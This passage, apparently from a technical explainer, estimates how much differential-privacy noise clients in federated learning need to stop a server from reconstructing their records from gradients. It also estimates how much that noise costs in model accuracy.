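Even after 1,000 rounds, the server would misjudge about 13 of 1,000 strips. To recover one of the record's features with a typical error of 0.1, the server has to reduce the noise in the difference to at most 0.02, which takes at least 5,000 rounds. Clients need ten times as much noise to get the same protection over 100 rounds as over one.

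Making a yes-or-no guess in each round and taking the majority would need about 57% more rounds than averaging the numbers. *Privately Estimating Black-Box Statistics* (2025) also notes that noisy binary search, a common tool in differentially private algorithms, loses information by reducing a noisy number to one bit. The paper leaves a search that uses the full number to future work.

These figures are calculations for the bias gradient alone, and a server that also uses the weight gradients could do better. The recovery rates in the last section all come from gradients without added noise, so they do not show how much noise would have stopped the attacks.

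The protection reduces accuracy because the noise also disturbs honest training. An honest server needs only the average over all records, so the damage shrinks with more data. For a layer with 1,000 neurons and 561 features, suppose the noise on each gradient entry has a standard deviation equal to the maximum length of one record's gradient. Averaged over 4,096 records, the noise on the whole layer is about 0.18 times as long as that maximum. For a client with 32 records, it is 23 times as long, so the client's update is almost entirely noise.

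When clients distrust the server, more noise is needed, because each client has to add enough to protect its own update. If 128 clients with 32 records each do so, the noise in their joint average is about 11 times as large as if one trusted party had added it once. Noise partly averages out over many training steps, so the model's error need not grow by the same factor. The loss of accuracy depends on the model and the data, and developers can measure it only by training with and without the noise.
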